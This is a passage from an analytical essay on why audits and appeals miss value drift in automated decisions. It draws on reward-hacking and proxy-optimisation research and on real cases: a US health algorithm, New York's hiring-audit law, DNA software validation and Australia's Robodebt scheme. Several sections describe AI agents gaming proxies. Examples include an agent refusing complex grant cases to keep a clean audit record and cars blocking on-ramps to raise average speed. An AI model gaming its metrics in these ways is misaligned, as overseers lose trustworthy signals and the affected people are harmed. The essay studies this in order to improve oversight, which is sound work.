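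The result changes if the tasks help each other. In the teaching example, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how quickly extra effort on one task gets harder as the teacher puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks, possibly below zero. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward test scores more.

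The city's four cells share a fixed number of grants, so each extra grant for a simple case leaves one fewer for a complex case. One of the audited metrics, mistaken payments to ineligible people, could even cause a shift toward simple cases. These mistakes are most likely in complex cases, so if engineers tune an agent to avoid them, it can keep a perfect record by refusing complex cases and spending the money on simple ones.

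Unlike the builder, an AI system may have learned some of the values its designers wanted during training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model to allow for this. The agent's behaviour depends partly on what the evaluation rewards, with weight λ, and partly on what the designer values, with weight 1 − λ. The paper proves that if effort is limited and brings diminishing returns, the agent will put too little of it into the qualities that nobody evaluates.

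For example, take two equally valuable qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true value, and λ is one half, so the agent is half guided by the right values. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the agent spends 80% on the measured quality and only 20% on the other.

This pressure arises only if the metrics influence how the agent behaves. The builder's fixed fee suggests excluding audit metrics from the agent's training and from decisions about which updates to keep. This is difficult because audits are usually meant to make the organisation respond to their results.

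### When maximising a proxy does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage this pressure can do in a world with L attributes that a person cares about, where more of each attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, gaining more of one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

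Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the proxy would not yet have reached its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others drop to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total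 value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

The second theorem gives *compactness* as the condition under which low enough floors can make the loss arbitrarily large. Compactness requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

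In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He imagines a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose total value is x + y. A state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither feature is below zero. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, its value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why maximising the proxy does harm in the first and some good in the second. It also rules out any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such worlds.

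Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible state keeps at least one of the omitted features above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and today's world is better than any feasible world where that feature is at its floor. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

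In the city, Actual Balance would hold if residents preferred the original pattern of grants to any affordable pattern in which complex cases got nothing. That is plausible, but it is a value judgement that the city's metrics can't settle. If only Minimal Balance holds, the agent may neglect complex cases and still do better than the office it replaced.

These theorems apply only imperfectly to audits. They describe a system that maximizes its proxy, whereas an audit often requires only a pass, and a system that has passed comfortably may gain nothing by raising its score further. The theorems also describe the end state but not how long it takes to reach, and a city that replaces its agent every two years might never get near it.

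*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any simplified proxy is completely safe. It calls a proxy *hackable* if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy but lower the true value. Suppose a robot can either clean or leave each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no choice that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

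The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the attic on half of all days then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen every day, though it is worth less. Skalse and colleagues prove that when behaviour can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true value does, apart from trivial cases such as one that scores all behaviour the same. Approval rates vary continuously, so any simplified metric for the city's agent is hackable. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and that people have usually avoided the problem in practice.

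The system's capability matters a great deal here. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed objective, have been benign. It proves that under certain conditions a fixed outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe only if the system is very capable, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount even produces valuable results. By the same reasoning, a crude scoring tool is less likely than a capable agent to discover that refusing complex cases protects its record.

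### Adding a metric after each discovery

Auditors can respond by adding a metric whenever someone finds a harm that the old ones missed. Once a caseworker notices what has happened to complex cases, the auditor can compare their approval rate with that of simple cases, which reduces the number of unmeasured directions from two to one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy at regular intervals can work. At each review, the person checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use. Each round improves things if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and if it lowers an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy. The process can continue until the leading attributes all matter equally. If the robot might waste resources, there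 is no such guarantee, and in the worst case the person does best to switch it off immediately.

Neth replies that this procedure requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, but they used a proxy because they couldn't do that. He considers a weaker rule, stopping as soon as things get worse, which only requires people to know whether true value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to know if the effects take years to appear or if something else, such as a recession, is making life worse at the same time.

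Adding metrics therefore works best when people can notice harm soon and without the metrics. A refused applicant, for example, may notice it before any auditor does. Adding metrics works less well if the system is growing. Wang and Huang describe a familiar cycle in which engineers fix one form of gaming and another appears in a place they weren't monitoring. They also argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because someone has to check each tool and each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluator with two metrics per tool would cover at most 36 percent of these with 10 tools and 19 percent with 20.

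The city has a similar problem, since adding one yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells from 1,024 to 2,048. But these counts give every item equal weight. If a few attributes account for most of what residents care about, the auditor can check those and ignore most of the rest.

### Secret and random metrics

If a system or its vendor games the audit, the auditor could hide the metrics. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. Under a transparent scheme, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer keeps secret which task will bring the larger reward, it is safer for a worker who dislikes risk to put effort into both. This reduces gaming but exposes the worker to more risk. In some environments, the secret scheme is better overall.

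This argument for secrecy only works if the audited party dislikes risk. An AI agent that has learned to maximise its average score may not, and would aim for the best result across the metrics it expects. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the audited organisation must publish the auditor's report, as platforms must under the Digital Services Act. And it doesn't help detect drift that isn't a response to the audit, such as a change of values that arrives with a new model, because two secret linear statistics miss as many directions as two public ones.

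Drawing new metrics at random for each audit avoids that last problem, because the unseen directions change every time. Suppose the city's auditor flips a coin for each of the four cells, adding that cell's approval rate for heads and subtracting it for tails. Of the 16 possible combinations, 10 would give a different result after the agent's shift than before it. The auditor would need the earlier decisions to make the comparison, and would learn only that something had changed. A random combination of cells isn't a criterion, so it can't support a finding by itself.

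Drawing from a pool of attributes that people already care about would be more practical. If drift affects one of ten attributes and the auditor examines one at random each year, the chance of finding it within ten years is about 65 percent. Examining three a year gives about the same chance within three years. If the drift appears only in a particular combination of two attributes, a randomly drawn pair has a 1 in 45 chance of being the right one.

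Choosing which attributes to audit at random also improves incentives, since a vendor who knows the pool but not the draw has reason to do reasonably well on everything in it. This works when the pool is broad, the draw happens after the decisions are made, and each attribute comes up often enough to matter to the vendor. It doesn't protect an attribute that nobody thought to put in the pool.

### Relying on correlation

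The most hopeful reply is that unmeasured values tend to move with measured ones, so a large drift will eventually show up in the metrics. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested when this correlation persists in five simulated settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and chatbot training. In each, they chose a proxy that correlated with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as typical human driving.

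For traffic, the true goal was short journeys for everyone and the proxy was average speed. The two go together when people drive normally. When the researchers trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving on the true measure. In all five settings, unrestrained pursuit of the proxy did worse than ordinary behaviour.

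Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised the systems for straying from ordinary behaviour. With a well-chosen penalty, the systems beat ordinary behaviour in every setting, and the traffic score was only about half as bad as that of normal driving. A theorem explains why. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true value under the old behaviour, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

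where both gains are in standard deviations and χ² measures how far the new mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one.

To apply the formula to the city, suppose one of its metrics had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value of each decision, and has not changed since. A small shift, to 55 percent approval for simple cases and 45 percent for complex ones, gives a χ² of 0.01, and the theorem guarantees that true value has fallen by no more than 0.075 standard deviations. The shift to 90 and 10 percent gives a χ² of 0.64, which raises that limit to 0.6 standard deviations. So correlation offers protection while the system behaves much as it used to, but less as its behavior moves further away.

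To use this guarantee, the auditor must know how much the overall pattern of decisions has changed. The audited metrics don't measure that, though statistical tests for change might. The correlation may also hold on average but fail for some people. For example, a US algorithm used health costs as a proxy for illness and underestimated how sick Black patients were.

A correlation in past decisions also doesn't constrain what happens in new kinds of cases. In the mathematics of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the correlation places no limit on the true value of any combination of situation and action that never occurred under the old behaviour. If the city opens its grants to people it has never served before, such as the self-employed, its past decisions can't show whether a good score still means those people are treated well.

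## Three audits that passed or missed the harm

The city and its hardship grants are invented, but real checks on software have had similar gaps. Researchers have documented three in detail, in US health care, hiring and criminal courts.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients who need it most. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used.

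The criterion was health need, because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs. Need is hard to measure, so the manufacturer trained the software to predict a proxy, each patient's medical costs for the year. This was normal in the industry and made some sense, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also measured accuracy by how well algorithms predicted costs when it compared the ten most widely used ones, including this one.

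On that metric the software looked accurate and fair. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, as they would if the cost predictions weren't biased by race. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The software also didn't use race as an input.

The metric left out illness. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their costs were similar only because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with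 the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the reasons, software that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on who qualified, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. Retraining the product would probably raise it less. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted costs and 26.7 percent under one that predicted chronic conditions.

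Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the bias, but they did little to make up for what the metric omitted. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, whereas picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

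The researchers found the omission because they had data that outsiders rarely get. Most such algorithms are proprietary, but by working with a large academic hospital, they obtained the software's inputs, scores and objective for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital's records already contained the evidence of illness, but nobody needed it to check predictions of cost.

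The researchers then approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues report that it cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This version was experimental, and the plan was to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

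### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law took effect in July 2023.

The law requires employers to commission and publish an audit, but it sets no score that a tool must reach, so auditors have no standard under it for reporting that a tool falls short. The city's guidance tells employers that they don't have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and since December 2025 New York State's statute has expressly allowed claims based on discriminatory effect without intent. An employer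 that publishes a bad result and keeps using the tool therefore takes a legal risk.

The metric is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The rates are 50 percent and 45 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Many people check such ratios against the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this tool would pass.

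Now suppose that half the men and half the women are over fifty, and that the tool advanced only younger applicants. It rejected all 100 older applicants, yet the impact ratio is still 0.9. The law requires auditors to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age, disability or pregnancy.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors compare how often members of each group score above the median. This can hide a gap near the top. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

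The audits also leave out whole stages of hiring. Under the city's rules, a candidate is someone who has already applied, so an audit doesn't have to cover software that selects who sees a job advert or whom a recruiter contacts. The law doesn't cover decisions about pay or dismissal. It applies to a screening tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Auditors also test each tool separately, although an applicant may have to get past several tools and an interviewer.

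Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. They also leave people whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculation, though they must report how many there are.

Even a very low impact ratio needn't stop an employer from using a tool. To show auditors what to calculate, the city published a worked example about software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, women have an impact ratio of 0.82 when the auditor compares only the sexes, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 when the auditor combines sex and race. The groups are tiny, with only 12 Asian women, so a real auditor would have to be careful, but the law wouldn't require the employer to investigate.

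People discovered these gaps when they began collecting the published audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city kept no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, but found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, outsiders can't tell how many of the other companies were breaking it.

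Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true figure could be higher, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all those applicants had belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers consider that unlikely. If they resembled the applicants whose details were known, 28 percent of the ratios would be below 0.8.

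Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool in use. About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Others pooled data from many employers, so an employer could publish an audit that contained few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues also cite earlier research that blamed industry lobbying, in part, for the law's narrow definition of a tool and its omission of traits such as age and disability.

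In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same group. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the tools work well, since an applicant may never learn that software screened them out.

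DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits itself, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns employers that the responsible department has since become more aggressive in general. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

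Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't change what they measure. The Comptroller assessed how well the city enforced the law as written. Even if every employer complied, the audits wouldn't have to compare applicants by age.

### A standard for DNA software

When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, forensic laboratories often interpret it with *probabilistic genotyping software*. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if they did not. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it in an exercise called internal validation. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, by Angela Jin and colleagues, treats these validations as audits and examines five reports on them.

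The criterion was ASB 018, a standard published in 2020 by a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. Jin and colleagues interpret its purpose as making laboratories work out the software's limits and use it only within them. For example, a laboratory might find that results become unreliable with more than four contributors and refuse to analyse such samples. But the standard's wording is much weaker. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and "consider" what happens if an analyst misjudges the number of contributors.

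The metrics were mostly error rates. In its 2024 report, the Maryland State Police laboratory recorded false positives in up to 1.3 percent of tests and false negatives in up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The laboratory had not stated what error rate would have been too high. The people applying the standard had to decide what "as expected" meant, as they did with "reasonable certainty" in the Digital Services Act audits.

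Jin and colleagues found that all five reports could count as compliant. They gave every ambiguous requirement its most lenient reading, to find the least a laboratory could do and still comply. Only Maryland's report claimed to comply, and three were older than the standard. The result shows what the standard's wording permits, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. It also suggests that laboratories could satisfy the standard without changing their practices.

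Yet the reports fell short of the standard's aims at all five stages of an audit.

| Stage | Aim | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | Test the software together with the analysts who operate it | Two gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts have to estimate in real cases |
| Setting expectations | Define acceptable performance before testing | Described good results as "high" or "intuitive", often without a threshold |
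| Measuring performance | Test enough samples of varied types | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, and one tested precision on a single sample |
| Judging the results | Decide which failures are unacceptable and restrict use accordingly | None called a failure unacceptable or ruled out a type of sample because of one |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Often described samples vaguely or left out data needed to check a claim |

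The most serious omission was probably the analyst. In tests for New York City's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then failed to identify some people whose DNA was present. A laboratory that enters the true number in its tests will never see this error. The report suggested that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts could do this.

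Two of the researchers uncovered these gaps partly through their work in court. They often testify as expert witnesses about DNA evidence, and they had examined dozens of validation studies and seen laboratories cite ASB 018 in criminal cases. The public repository they searched held only these five reports, all on STRmix. Because 91 US laboratories use that program, roughly a hundred such reports probably exist.

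Courts have relied on this kind of compliance. Before a jury hears scientific evidence, a US judge may hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough, and one of several factors is whether standards control how the technique operates. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court accepted that a DNA program complied with the relevant standards, including those of the board that wrote ASB 018, and held that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". Jin and colleagues don't claim that the evidence in *Anderson* was wrong, but a judge who takes compliance as a sign of quality may be relying on tests that never established when the software fails.

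Validation can protect defendants when it sets limits. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated. If a laboratory sets no such range, the defence can't challenge the evidence on that ground.

### Fixed omissions and drift

None of the three cases involves an AI agent whose values drifted. The health software predicted costs from the start, the New York law never required a comparison by age, and ASB 018 always had vague wording. The cases are good evidence that a standard can omit something important, but they don't show that a system's decisions will move in the direction the standard doesn't check.

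Somebody also found each omission eventually, but omissions that nobody has found can't appear in a list like this, so these three cases are little evidence of how often omissions stay hidden. Discovery can be slow. The patient data in the health study began in 2013, and the results appeared in 2019. The analysis still applied because the software was still predicting costs. If a system changes every few months, researchers could spend years studying a version that is no longer in use.

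### Whether better metrics are the remedy

The health algorithm is the best argument for better metrics. Changing what the software predicted removed most of the measured bias with fairly little loss of accuracy. In the researchers' experiments, the 3 percent of patients ranked highest by a model that predicted costs accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for a model that predicted chronic conditions.

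Much of the advice from the other two cases is similar. Gerchick and colleagues want hiring audits to cover more traits, compare groups across the whole range of scores, and show how much missing data could change the results. Jin and colleagues want laboratories to state in advance which samples they will analyse and what would count as failure. The standard wouldn't have to set one threshold for everybody to do this.

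The opposing view is that any list will omit something, and the improved metrics already seem to have gaps. People who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may still understate illness in the same patients whom the cost metric failed. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked laboratory results, but they compared only Black and White patients and couldn't study combinations of racial and ethnic identities. Gerchick and colleagues concede that following all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough. Auditors could still miss seemingly neutral data that stands in for a protected trait, or harm that arises when several tools and human decisions interact.

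Longer lists also need more data. Many applicants don't give their race or sex, and they may be even less willing to tell an employer about a disability or pregnancy.

This objection is correct, but it is a poor reason to keep a bad metric. A revised health model that removes 84 percent of a known bias is worth having even if it misses something else. The objection is stronger against an institution that improves its list and then stops looking. In all three cases, people found the omission by examining material that the original check didn't use or that nobody had put together, such as patients' laboratory results, audits scattered across employers' websites, and validation reports that defence experts read closely.

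Better metrics also can't fix a failure to act on existing ones. More than half the New York audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and Maryland's laboratory published its own false negative rate, but no rule in either case set the level at which somebody had to respond. Requiring an investigation when a result crosses a set threshold would help more in these cases than adding another metric.

Keeping old records and making them public would help with both problems. Some New York employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies to compare one year with the next.

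## Appeals: what one person's case can reveal

A person who appeals a decision may know about a harm that no metric covers. But the body that hears the appeal usually sees only that one case, whereas value drift is a change across many cases.

### One appeal, step by step

Suppose an agency can waive a welfare debt if the person's circumstances are special, as Australian agencies can. Its decision system used to waive the debts of 60 percent of people who had been seriously ill. It now does so for 30 percent of them, although the law and the agency's policy haven't changed. A man who spent two months in hospital asks for a waiver, and the system refuses.

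He first has to learn of the decision. He expects a letter because he made a request, but agencies also make decisions that nobody requested. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Ombudsman, describes a woman whose debt notices went to her parents' address, where she hadn't lived for years. The man's letter arrives and gives reasons for refusing him. The agency could have sent the same letter to someone it refused two years earlier, so he can't tell from it that refusals have become more common.

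Next he has to suspect a fault. This is easiest when a decision conflicts with something the person already knows. One woman in Glenn's report had payslips for the period in dispute, and once staff used them, her debt fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21. The man has no equivalent of a payslip, so to suspect drift he would need to know how the agency had treated other people who had been ill.

The Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* (2025) describes how he can challenge the refusal under the current Australian process. The agency reviews its decision first. An independent tribunal can then review the case, and review it again if he is still unhappy. He won't learn how many other people have filed similar appeals. The tribunal could find out, but only if someone sorts and counts them.

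He then gets his case record, which contains his medical letters, the refusal and the reasons for it. The record doesn't include other people's files or show what an earlier version of the system would have decided.

Finally, the tribunal applies the rule to the facts. In many appeals, it can overturn a decision only if the agency got the facts or law wrong or went beyond its discretion. Here the agency considered his illness, weighed it against how the debt arose, and reached a result the law permits, so the tribunal upholds the refusal. A thousand similar refusals wouldn't change the outcome, because in each appeal the tribunal decides only whether the agency was entitled to refuse that person. Courts that review lawfulness face a similar limit.

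### People who don't appeal

Drift often benefits some people at others' expense. If the agency waives fewer debts for people who have been ill and more for everyone else, those who gain have no reason to appeal. Other people never learn that there was a decision. Patients whom the health algorithm ranked too low for extra care, for example, probably got no refusal letter.

Appealing also takes skill and confidence. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that in US civil courts, where many people have no lawyer, due process must cover how courts make their decisions accurate at scale, as well as procedures for those able to use them.

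### What a low reversal rate means

An agency may cite a low *reversal rate*, the share of appeals that overturn its decisions, as evidence of quality. But this rate depends on who appeals. Suppose two offices each refuse 1,000 people, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 50 | 15 |
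| Appeals against correct refusals | 45 | 140 |
| Reversal rate | 53% | 10% |

Office B makes three times as many mistakes but has a much lower reversal rate. This could happen if its letters are so confusing that people can't see the mistakes in their cases and don't appeal, while many people whose decisions were correct appeal in the hope of winning.

An agency can also lower the rate by conceding cases it expects to lose. If Office A conceded 40 of the 50 strong appeals before their hearings, its rate would fall to 18 percent, although its original decisions would be no better. And if the tribunal overturns only unlawful decisions, lawful drift won't raise the rate.

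### Quality checks on mass decisions

Some agencies check their own decisions without waiting for an appeal. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) studies such programmes at three US agencies and tests one of them, at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board, which rules on veterans' benefits, randomly selected draft decisions for a team of elite attorneys, who corrected legal errors. The official aim was for veterans to take fewer cases to court and for courts to send fewer back.

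Because selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. Ames and colleagues compared them using data on more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed cases fared no better. They conclude that the board used the programme to give Congress and other overseers an appearance of accuracy.

Ames had been the board's chief of quality review and had designed a pilot of a different approach, so he knew the programme well but also had a stake in the alternative. The large dataset and random selection make the main result hard to dismiss. But the attorneys were looking for legal errors, so the study doesn't show whether they could have spotted lawful drift in the same files.

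### Robodebt: a fault that tribunals found

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what can happen after an appeal body detects a fault. The scheme was unlawful, so it can't show whether appeals detect lawful drift.

The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year. Unless the recipient supplied better information, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered.

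For example, someone might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging turned this into $500 every fortnight, so the person appeared to have an income while they were out of work. If $500 was too high an income for a full payment, the system recorded a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty.

Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. For 2016–17, the department planned roughly 783,000 reviews and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), adds that the debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Hundreds of people appealed despite these obstacles.

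In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate using fortnightly salary records. Other members reached similar conclusions. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), the judge who then led the tribunal, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted its use. Members objected in roughly four out of five of these cases.

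### Why the rulings didn't stop the scheme

The department corrected the debts of people who won and kept using averaging on everyone else. It justified this by saying that some tribunal members had accepted the method. Its lawyers saw no legal error in Carney's ruling, and the department did not appeal it or tell the tribunal about it in later cases.

The tribunal didn't publish decisions from its first level of review, so other applicants couldn't cite them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the dispute public. Kyrou quotes advice from May 2018 against appealing one case because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

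Some officials didn't know about the rulings. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the woman who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a 2017 decision that the debts were unenforceable. Neither of the two departments involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, identifying the legal principles in them and raising important cases with senior staff, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

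Automation made it easier to correct one person's result without changing the rule behind it. *Technological Due Process*, a law review article on automated government, observes that such systems combine individual decisions with rulemaking. A tribunal could correct one debt, but the averaging rule stayed in the software and kept producing others.

*Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* takes the opposing view that one person's hearing can influence the government's aims and even stop it from acting. Individual cases did eventually help end Robodebt, but they were in the Federal Court. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt there in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case. A second challenge, by Deanna Amato, ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

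The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman's 2017 inquiry drew on many complaints, so it gave a wider view than any single appeal. Glenn examined the accuracy of debts, the penalty, the letters, the website and the help available to recipients. He found serious problems with how the department treated people and recommended improvements. He chose not to comment on the policy's rationale, and his report did not examine whether the law allowed averaging.

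Glenn was satisfied that debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. Software can pass this weak test by averaging an annual figure correctly, yet still get a person's fortnightly income wrong. He also noted that about 20 percent of people contacted owed nothing, much the same as under the old manual process, but that figure couldn't show whether the other 80 percent owed the right amount.

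He did come close to the central problem. He asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, learned that it hadn't, and suggested testing a large sample.

The Ombudsman's office had also asked about legality. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the office a misleading explanation of earlier legal advice, which had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers then cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 Glenn's successor drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report, but removed it after pressure from the department's head. The published version, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that April, found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

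Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that appeals can't find faults. Tribunal members repeatedly found this fault because the law required them to look at fortnightly income. If a system lawfully became less generous, they would have no such rule to apply.

### Full merits review

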